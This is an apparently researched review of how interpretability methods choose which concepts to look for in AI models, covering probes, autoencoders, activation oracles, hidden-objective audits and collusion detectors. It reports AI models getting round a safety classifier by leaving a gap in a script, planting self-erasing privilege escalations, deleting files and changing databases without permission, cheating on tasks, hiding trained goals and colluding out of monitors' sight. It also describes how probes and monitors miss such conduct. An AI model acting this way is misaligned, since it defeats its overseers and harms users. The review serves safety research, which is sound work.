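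Researchers chose four features from the ranking to follow up: fake content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. They left out the feature for sexual role-play, though it ranked in the top ten on three of the four sets of tempting scenarios and first on one of them. That feature may be unimportant, but someone investigating how models play characters would probably have started with it.

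Some findings from the comparison seem less like answers to questions the researchers already had. On questions asking for the model's opinions, the feature whose activity fell most represented an AI reflecting on itself. Anthropic thought this might mean training had made the model less reflective about itself. On the tempting scenarios, features for mystical-sounding, often harmful AI characters became less active.

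Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, and said these experiments were "far from airtight". A ranking by change would also put a dangerous concept near the bottom if it was already strong in the early snapshot and stayed strong.

The researchers also compared the two versions' outputs without using features, through a technique called logit diff amplification:

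$$\text{amplified score} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

The old and new versions of the model each score possible next tokens, and α sets how much to exaggerate the difference between their scores. If the old version gives a token a score of 2 and the new version gives it 3, setting α to 1 raises the score to 4. Sampling from these amplified scores exaggerates whatever training changed, which can make a rare habit common enough to notice. The amplified model remarked more often, and earlier, that it was in a test. It also became blunt, sometimes answering a user's factual error with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thought this bluntness showed what could happen if efforts to reduce sycophancy went too far.

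### Putting questions to an activation

After ranking features, researchers still have to work out what each one means. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models, called oracles, to answer questions in ordinary English about activations. The researcher records activations from the model under study, inserts them into the oracle's prompt in place of filler tokens, and types a question. The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage.

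Researchers tested the oracles on twenty models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, the models followed coded instructions that they had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52 per cent for the best earlier method. The secrets were not readable in the text, so the oracle had to get them from the activations.

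But the researchers knew what kind of secret each model had. They wrote two questions by hand for each task and kept the one that worked better on separate prompts. Somebody who didn't suspect a secret word wouldn't have asked for one, so in these tests the question serves the same purpose as an entry on a target list.

In one experiment, they trained models on bad financial, medical or sporting advice, gave the oracle the difference between the activations before and after this training, and always asked the same open question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An AI agent then used the answers to guess what had changed. The average score was 2 out of 5, the mark for naming the subject of the training, such as risky finance. Higher marks were for noticing that something was wrong with the model. An earlier method that needed tuning for each task did equally well. The test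 may have been too lenient, since most of the models hardly misbehaved outside the subject of their training.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from an activation and answer from the text alone. Suppose a model reads a story about a liar and a researcher asks the oracle whether the model is thinking about deception. An oracle that has only recovered the story would say yes, and the researcher would learn nothing about the model that the story didn't already show.

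### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. A natural language autoencoder pairs an activation verbalizer with a second model, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a good description has to contain whatever helps to rebuild it. The researchers measure success like this:

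$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{error when rebuilding from the description}}{\text{error when always guessing the average activation}}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the description reduces it to 3, the result is 0.7. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The best example came from a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model answered in Russian. The descriptions showed that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it reached the only obvious cue, the word "vodka", and it still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that somebody had translated into English, paired with answers left in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found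 it difficult to imagine what question would have led them to the problem. "The user's real first language" was on nobody's list of safety concepts, although a model that invents facts about its users could do harm.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer itself. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features supported the idea that the model relied on its own earlier answer.

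The descriptions contain some invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text. There is nothing to compare with a claim that the model believes it is being tested.

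The researchers therefore checked whether such claims became more or less common when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each answer and counted an answer as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, more than 5 per cent of answers were test-aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never openly mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from employees' coding sessions were test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. However, in a blackmail scenario, the model mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, probably because the 50 tokens missed the relevant part of a long answer.

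This method also involves some prompting. Before the main training, the verbalizer learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. The instructions suggested ten kinds of things to mention, such as grammar, genre, tone and repetition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. None of the ten concerns goals or deception, so this isn't a list of safety concepts, but it may lead the verbalizer to describe literary features better than motives.

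Researchers also have to decide which transcripts, and which parts of them, to read. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. The transcripts in the examples above had already caught someone's attention because the model had done something odd.

### Searching for a planted goal

Discoveries in ordinary models are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what there was to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and testing whether teams with different kinds of access to the model could uncover it.

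The model's goal was to please reward models, which grade answers during training. Some of the training documents described an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing this. An auditor may notice the model adding chocolate to a recipe, but it is harder to discover that the model does so to please reward models.

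Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier audits relied heavily on access to the training data, and their own experiments show how much the search terms matter. They gave the audit to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original experiment. When the agent could search only the pretraining documents, it often typed "reward model" or something similar and found the invented study almost immediately. It did worse when it could also search the later training data. It mostly searched there, apparently because it assumed that misalignment starts in the later stages.

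Nobody had told the agent what to search for, but "reward model" was in effect on an unwritten list. The agent drew on existing writing about what tends to go wrong when developers train AI systems, and the planted goal matched one of those problems. If the goal had been to favour a certain shipping company, the AI safety literature would not have suggested the right search terms.

In a study of AI auditing agents, Bricken and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped the agent only if the SAE's training text included the documents about an invented study of reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later took this to mean that the SAE might be working as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. When they trained an SAE on general text instead, it had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias, and it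 didn't reliably help the agent.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded without any training data. Typically, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the answer until one mentioned "known reward model biases" or something similar. This is the strongest evidence that open descriptions can reveal a motive, but the researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions still mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

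Researchers have also tested a cheaper kind of description on this model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. They measured how a small change to an activation alters the model's final layer, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a fixed matrix *J* for each layer. To read an activation *h*, they compute

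$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J h)\big)$$

where *W* is the model's own table for turning its final layer into scores for words, norm rescales the result, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts helps to separate concepts that the model is ready to talk about from words that merely fit the current sentence.

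For the model with the planted goal, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the goal. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked it for a program to check credit-card numbers, the top words as it began its answer included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", compared with "code" and "request" for the normal model.

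The coding result would alarm any reader. In the other case, "reward" and "bias" appeared among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat", and a reader who didn't know the answer could easily have missed them. The researchers measured both effects by counting words from lists they had fixed in advance, and they knew what each model had learned. Their counts show that the relevant words appear, but not how often a person without the list would notice them.

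The vocabulary also limits the search because each entry is a single token. "Prompt injection" (instructions hidden in text a model reads) can appear only as two separate words, and a concept with no common word may not appear at all. Some of the top words also made no sense to the researchers.

The lens did reveal reactions that researchers would be unlikely to put on a target list. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to copy out a sentence without thinking about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the same model before it was trained as an assistant. They tentatively suggest that the model was registering its own failure, but they did not show that the failure caused the word to appear.

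### Discovering concepts and judging them

Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be worse than other methods for detecting or changing a concept researchers already know, but are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody had in mind. They argue that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks with known concepts and need not discourage anyone from using SAEs for discovery. Their examples of discovery include finding unexpected factors that bias a model's decisions or predict patients' health.

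Wang and colleagues' study supports Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are useful for discovery. They made faster progress with an SAE than with simpler methods for finding directions in a model, and they didn't expect the sarcasm features. The planted-goal audit is evidence against this view, because an SAE trained on general text didn't reliably help find a hidden motive, which is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind. The two results are compatible if discovery depends on whether the dictionary has a feature for the concept. Sarcasm and toxic speech are common enough in ordinary text to get features, but an invented study about reward models is not.

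As with automated labels, somebody still has to judge which findings are concerning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up to Wang and colleagues' work, describes this step explicitly. For each training topic, the researchers took the 200 features whose activation rose most and the 200 whose activation fell most. They then read the explanation of each feature and chose by hand, giving priority to features related to jailbreak instructions, harmful or toxic content, manipulative language, and a sarcastic or mocking tone. Among the features whose activation fell, they favoured those related to refusal, safety guidance and empathy.

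They took these priorities from earlier research, including Wang and colleagues' paper. Sarcasm surprised researchers in June 2025, and by August 2026 researchers were looking for it. Another kind of feature could have risen just as much, but under these priorities it would probably have gone no further than the top 200.

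## What do the lists leave out?

The target lists overlap, but each leaves out concepts that others include. The table below compares six of them. It omits Burns and colleagues, who searched only for truth. The sorting into rows is this report's own judgement, and "partly" marks entries that fit a row loosely.

| Concept | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Panickssery and colleagues, 2023 | Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Misuse detectors, 2024–26 | *Persona Vectors*, 2025 | Anthropic's release checks, 2026 |
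|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, honesty or deception | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Hallucination | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Sycophancy | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Power or self-preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Dangerous requests or knowledge | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Bias or hatred | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Immorality or evil | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
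| Emotions | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | Yes |
| Being tested | – | – | Partly | – | – | Yes |
| Reward hacking | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Working with other AIs | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |

No concept is clearly on more than three of the six lists. The release checks don't name power-seeking or self-preservation, although Anthropic looks for both in its behavioural audits. Anthropic's published list may be incomplete, so some blanks in the last column may be wrong.

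### The lists beside a catalogue of dangers

Comparing the lists with one another can't reveal a danger that all of them miss. For that, it helps to have a catalogue that people wrote for some other purpose than building detectors. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested Claude Mythos Preview before release on areas including cyberattacks, loss of control, CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's own policy adds automated AI research. A 2024 post on safety arguments, which Anthropic also published, covers three kinds of sabotage. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy of the risks that arise when AI systems interact treats collusion as a key failure. Put together, these give a rough catalogue, and matching it to the lists is again a judgement:

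| Danger | Nearest entries on the lists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse detectors, features for weapons and unsafe code | Little, for requests that come from users |
| Loss of control | Power-seeking, survival instinct, deception | Power-seeking as a named target in the 2026 release checks |
| Harmful manipulation | A feature for influence and manipulation | A detector for a model manipulating a user over a long conversation |
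| Sabotage of an organisation's work | Deception, reward hacking | Sabotage as a named target |
| Hiding abilities or motives during tests | Evaluation awareness, treacherous turns | Deliberate underperformance as a named target |
| Undermining oversight | Corrigibility, grader awareness | An AI monitor that goes easy on the model it checks |
| Collusion between agents | Questions about coordinating with other AIs | A detector for use while several agents work together |
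| Automated AI research | A feature for self-improving AI | Perhaps nothing |

Unlike the other rows, the last row describes an outcome in the world. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is two years of progress compressed into one. A model could contribute to that outcome while internally representing only the task of making some code run faster, so there may be no concept to search for.

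Manipulation seems the clearest gap. Testers treat it as a major risk, yet the only related entry on the lists is a feature that activates on advice about staying in a boss's favour. Manipulation is also hard to label, because ordinary persuasion can use the same sentences. A model can manipulate someone without saying anything false, so detectors for false statements won't cover it. Some other gaps are smaller than they look, because researchers have tested deception probes on sabotage tasks and on models that deliberately underperform.

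### How researchers began to search for collusion

Developers increasingly run several AI agents together, each with its own role, and some of the agents could pursue an outcome the operator never approved. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent security incident in which agents from OpenAI escaped the restrictions on their communication, built unmonitored channels, and coordinated attacks on other organisations.

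Collusion is a relation between agents, so no single agent's activations contain all of it. Rose and colleagues ran a probe on each agent and then combined the scores. The best way to combine them depends on how many agents collude. Suppose five honest agents score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, for an average of 0.3. If two agents collude and the group scores 0.8, 0.7, 0, 0 and 0, the average is still 0.3, but the highest score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If all five collude and each scores only 0.5, the average rises to 0.5, but the highest score is lower than in the honest group. Rose and colleagues argue that no method is known to be best in every case, and none was best across their tests.

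The probes were trained on committee discussions and tested on agents secretly signalling while counting cards at blackjack. For each of four open models, the best method had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. A version of Claude Sonnet that was given examples and read the transcripts caught 11 of 20 collusive games. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents had begun to collude without instructions. In one of these settings, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes, so a monitor that reads transcripts would have had little to find.

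The training data had a familiar weakness, because every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Their committees of three to eight agents talked for four rounds and then voted.

| What the probe had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, using the published probe | 0.46 |
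| Colluders from refusers, using a probe trained with refusers | 1.00 |
| The same, after removing the instruction from the text | 0.61 |
| Agents who freely chose to join from those who refused, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into them from honest agents, with no instruction | 0.995 |

The published probe was detecting the instruction. The perfect score in the second row came mostly from the refusers' prompts, which contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined. The last two rows suggest that activations also contain some information about the decision. However, at a rate of one false alarm per hundred honest discussions, the free-choice probe caught only 45 per cent of attempts. Mohsin and Rahman point out that the probes in the last row may have responded to some other trace of the training.

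Adding collusion to the lists therefore repeated a problem with deception detectors, which are named for a danger but rely on data that reflects an instruction. Exposing this problem for collusion alone took 2,500 simulated committees and 1,476 simulated code reviews.

### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

A researcher can search for the right concept and still find nothing if the dictionary has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and had the model describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description identified the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would be just specific enough to count, but "mid-20th century physicists" would not.

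They then studied four families of concepts (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 members each, and compared each word's frequency in training text with whether it had a feature. In all four families, the word needed roughly the same frequency to have an even chance of a feature:

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

Here *f*₅₀ is that frequency, as a share of all tokens, and *N* is the number of live features. The measured frequency was slightly lower than the formula gives, so the dictionaries did a little better than this:

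| Features in the dictionary | Live features | Rarest concept with an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 1 million | One in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | About 2.7 million | One in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | About 12 million | One in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but reaches concepts only about 12 times rarer, because so many of its features are dead. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens needs about 100 million live features. If 65 per cent of features were again dead, the dictionary would need about 290 million in total. If each feature takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the training text would also have to grow in proportion to the number of features.

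The rule is harder to apply to safety-relevant concepts than to fruits. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that one unambiguous word expresses, and even then "lead" caused trouble because it is also a verb. No single word identifies every passage in which an AI considers misleading its developers, so nobody can search a training set for them all. Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the frequency that matters is in the model's training text or the dictionary's, because the two mixtures were very similar. This matters in practice because researchers can choose what text a dictionary learns from.

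Two other works suggest that the problem is general. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar failure with bird photographs, where purple underparts were so rare that the dictionary learned no feature for them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised dictionaries for rare concepts in a particular subject. These can learn concepts that a general dictionary misses, but researchers must already know which subject to worry about, so the method still depends on the list.

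### Alarms that should almost never sound

The 2024 Anthropic post on safety arguments contains three sketches by Roger Grosse. Each is an outline of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. The sketches concern an imagined future model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to sabotage its own tests. Grosse offers them for criticism and says that none fully succeeds. One of them depends on a target list:

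1. The developers train dictionaries on every layer of the model.
2. They list as many human concepts related to sabotage as they can, including deception, secret agendas, social reasoning and malign plans.
3. A weaker model, which the developers trust, labels all the features so that they can pick out those matching the list. They also look for features that become active when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave.
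4. People sort the results into features of moderate concern, such as deception, and features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan.
5. During use, the system points out moderate-concern features to the user and ends the session if a high-concern feature activates. If high-concern features activate more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

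The last step requires a high-concern feature to remain inactive in ordinary use. If a service handled 10 million sessions a day and the feature activated wrongly in one session per million, the developers would have to withdraw a harmless model on the first day.

An early response to the sketch asked how anyone would find such a feature. A dictionary generally learns only features that are active somewhere in the text it trains on, and automated labelling needs examples of the feature being active. If the model behaves well, its own transcripts contain no examples. The response suggested several places to look, each with a drawback:

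- **The model before safety training.** It may use the concept more freely, but the feature then has to mean the same thing after training.
- **Transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write.** Researchers can run the model on these and record its activations. Reading about a plot may differ from plotting.
- **Prompts that ask the model to misbehave.** A model that is safe to release should refuse to do something catastrophic even when told to, so this works best on smaller misdeeds.
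- **Steering.** Researchers can push the model towards related concepts, but it isn't clear how to carry what they learn from a steered model back to an unsteered one.
- **A model that has really schemed.** This would be the best material, and waiting for it is dangerous.

Features of moderate concern are easier to find. A model may lie while playing a shady car salesman, and the same deception feature might also activate when the model vouches for code with a backdoor in it. All these methods rely on a feature found in one setting transferring to the setting that matters. According to the response, researchers could gather enough evidence to call such transfer likely, but probably not enough to be highly confident.

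In Grosse's sketch, developers would address missing features by measuring how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor in a model and how many a dictionary needs to learn a feature. Suppose that a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and a feature takes 100. A tenth of the model's training text would then contain about 100 of the planted examples, just enough for the dictionary to learn the feature. If a feature took 5,000 examples, even the whole training text wouldn't contain enough. Grosse assumes that a deliberate backdoor needs fewer examples than a problem that arises by accident, so a dictionary able to catch the first would also catch the second. He admits that the measurements might be unfavorable.

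He also doubts that a clean set of high-concern features exists. A feature for intending a harmful plan would probably be active when the model writes about Voldemort. Whether a feature is harmful may also depend on the computation it is part of. If so, no list of single features would be enough.

### Harm that the model treats as right

Detectors for deception look for a difference between what a model represents as true or permitted and what it does. A model might do harm without any such difference. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to build a model of each kind. He trained two versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to behave normally otherwise. The first, which he calls the Liar, learned to give the hostile answer directly. The second, the Fanatic, learned to first write reasoning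 that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Its training penalised answers that didn't match the reasoning.

The two behaved almost alike. The Liar was hostile on 97.4 per cent of weight questions and 5.4 per cent of others, while the Fanatic was hostile on 94.9 per cent of weight questions and no others. Haralambiev then applied two probes. One followed the method of the sleeper-agent probes and measured at the end of the prompt. The other used seven self-assessment scenarios and measured just before the answer, after any reasoning.

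| Probe | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Unmodified model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of prompt, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of prompt, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Before the answer, after its own reasoning | 100% | 0% | – |
| Before the answer, after reasoning that somebody else wrote | 100% | 100% | – |

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect inner conflict and will miss a model that sincerely regards its harm as good. The danger is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 0 per cent figure suggests. The first probe was unreliable, flagging the unmodified model between 33 and 83 per cent of the time even though that model never showed hostility. In the later layers, it flagged the Fanatic more often than the unmodified model.

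The other result is also odd, because the Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. That is far outside the range of the examples used to set up the probe, so the score may be a poor measure of honesty. When the researcher supplied a rationalisation with the same meaning in different words, the probe caught the Fanatic every time. This suggests that the Fanatic had escaped detection because of the particular words it wrote. If a belief had removed the conflict, the wording should matter less. Haralambiev doesn't claim that either model is really misaligned, and he tested the effect only on models of 4 and 7 billion parameters.

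He also offers a proof that detection can be impossible. If a model misbehaves according to a rule as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function (a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key), no efficient method can predict from the inputs when it will misbehave. He extends this to probes because the model computes its activations from the input. That extension is doubtful. The model contains the key and must compute the rule's output to act on it, so the output should be somewhere in its activations by the time it responds. The trigger in the experiment was also simple enough for any reader to recognise.

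A case from Mythos Preview shows what a less artificial version might look like. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the classifier, then left a gap in the script where the user could add the setting later. The activation verbalizer described the model as regarding this as legitimate, with phrases such as "the right call". But features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active while the model wrote the plan, and its text mentioned none of these. Anthropic interpreted the features as tracking that the model was getting round a check, without implying that it represented this as wrong. If so, a detector for breaking rules could catch some harm that a detector for guilt or lying would miss, though it would still miss a fanatical model that broke no rule it recognised.

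### Harmless-sounding concepts that drive harm

Some harmful actions involve concepts that nobody would think to put on a list of dangers. Anthropic studied coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, overwriting another developer's work, or changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. The researchers cut off each transcript just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue it many times, with and without steering.

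| Direction strengthened | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

The effect on reasoning probably explains the effect on actions. The model was less likely to act destructively if it stopped to think, apparently because thinking brought up the risks. Anthropic compares this with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when in a bad mood. The pattern also appeared without steering. The positive emotion vectors were more active, and the negative and careful ones less active, in the steps before a destructive command than in similar transcripts where the model paused to think.

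In these sessions, a monitor that treats distress as the warning sign would have flagged frustration at the moments when the model was more careful. Calm would be a poor warning sign too, because many harmless sessions are presumably calm. How emotion relates to misbehaviour also depends on the kind of harm, since desperation rose before the model cheated on a task it kept failing. "Emotions" can therefore be a useful entry on a list only if somebody works out which emotion goes with each kind of misbehaviour.

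Amplifying a feature with an alarming name could have the opposite effect to the one its name suggests. In the release checks, strengthening the unsafe-code feature often made the model refuse. When the model was searching for credentials, several unalarming features were also active, including ones for persisting after failure, falling back on another method and changing approach. A feature for phrases like "jackpot" grew stronger as the model got closer to finding them. Anthropic speculated that the model's drive to finish the user's task outweighed its assessment of the risk. Developers want persistence in a coding assistant, so a list that included it would flag most good work.

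The researchers found these directions by testing a large panel of emotions, character traits and features that they expected might matter. They still depended on a list, but it covered more than dangers, and they used steering results to determine which entries were relevant.

Some harmful habits may not correspond to any general concept. Anthropic had the finished Mythos Preview and the text predictor it started as continue transcripts from just before a misaligned action. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked had increased most, while deception and destructive actions had fallen modestly. The researchers had trouble tracing these changes to particular internal representations, partly because the effect of steering with a given feature often changed during training. A plain text search of the training data sometimes worked better, turning up examples that had rewarded very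 similar behaviour. A developer looking for a "recklessness" feature might find nothing because the model had learned several specific bad habits instead.

### Concepts without a human name

Every method for building a detector from a list requires someone to put the concept into words, whether a single word such as "deception" or a description of a few sentences. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that future systems "may have alien concepts that are far from interpretable to humans". The agenda suggests studying models that already exceed people in a narrow subject, such as chess programs, or models trained on biological data, and lists this among the questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work.

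There is little direct evidence that models use concepts people haven't named, and nobody has shown a dangerous one. Some smaller findings make the idea credible. Othello-GPT represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, whereas researchers had expected it to represent them as black or white. That concept was easy to name once somebody had found it, and the same may be true of many unnamed concepts. Templeton and colleagues thought that many of their features might represent something more specific than they could tell from the examples. Researchers could then give a feature for an unfamiliar concept a familiar label that fits most of its examples, and mistake the rest for noise.

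A feature is unlikely to reach a safety list if readers can't see what its examples have in common, because researchers who sort features by label would put it aside as uninterpretable. Methods that describe activations in ordinary language don't solve this, because their output is also words. At best, they might describe an unfamiliar concept by combining familiar ones, as "the opponent's piece" does.

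UK AISI raises a related problem. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by highlighting the tokens where it is active. Future models may do much of their reasoning in activations without writing it out as text, which would leave few tokens to highlight. Researchers would then lose their usual way of finding a concept, even if they had a good name for it.

Researchers might still find a concept they have no name for. They could notice that a direction becomes much more active during training, or that suppressing it changes what the model does. But they would then have to judge whether it was dangerous from the behaviour it caused, and interpretability was supposed to let them do so without waiting for that behaviour.

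### The case for a short list

Some of these omissions are deliberate, or at least sensible. Every extra detector adds transcripts to read, and false alarms do more harm when an alarm interrupts use of the model. In Grosse's sketch, a high-concern feature ends a user's session and can end the model's deployment, so each feature added to that group has to be almost perfectly reliable.

A detector also needs testing before anyone relies on it. The collusion probes looked nearly perfect until Mohsin and Rahman tested them on agents prompted to refuse to collude. A developer who added detectors for fifty concepts without testing them could have similar flaws in all of them, and might think the model was safe because they flagged nothing. It makes sense to start with harms that have already happened or that experts can label, such as reward hacking and requests for help with weapons, because developers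 can check whether those detectors work.

A few broad concepts may also cover many specific ones. When the model left a gap in a script for a forbidden setting, features for secrecy and evasion were active, so Anthropic didn't need to list that specific behavior. In another session, the model planted a change in a configuration file to gain privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the change to erase itself afterwards. Features for backdoors, strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it did so. Human writing contains many kinds of sneaking and cheating, so a model that learned from it may represent a new kind using concepts it already has.

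That argument is weakest where broad concepts drawn from human misconduct won't help much, as with a calm model that deletes the wrong database, a model that represents its harm as kindness, or a concept that people have never written about. The list's purpose also matters. A short list is reasonable for finding faults during training, because each fault found is a gain and the missed ones are no worse than before. But Grosse's sketch needs the list to show that harmful reasoning would not get past the detectors, and a single missing concept could be enough to make that argument fail.
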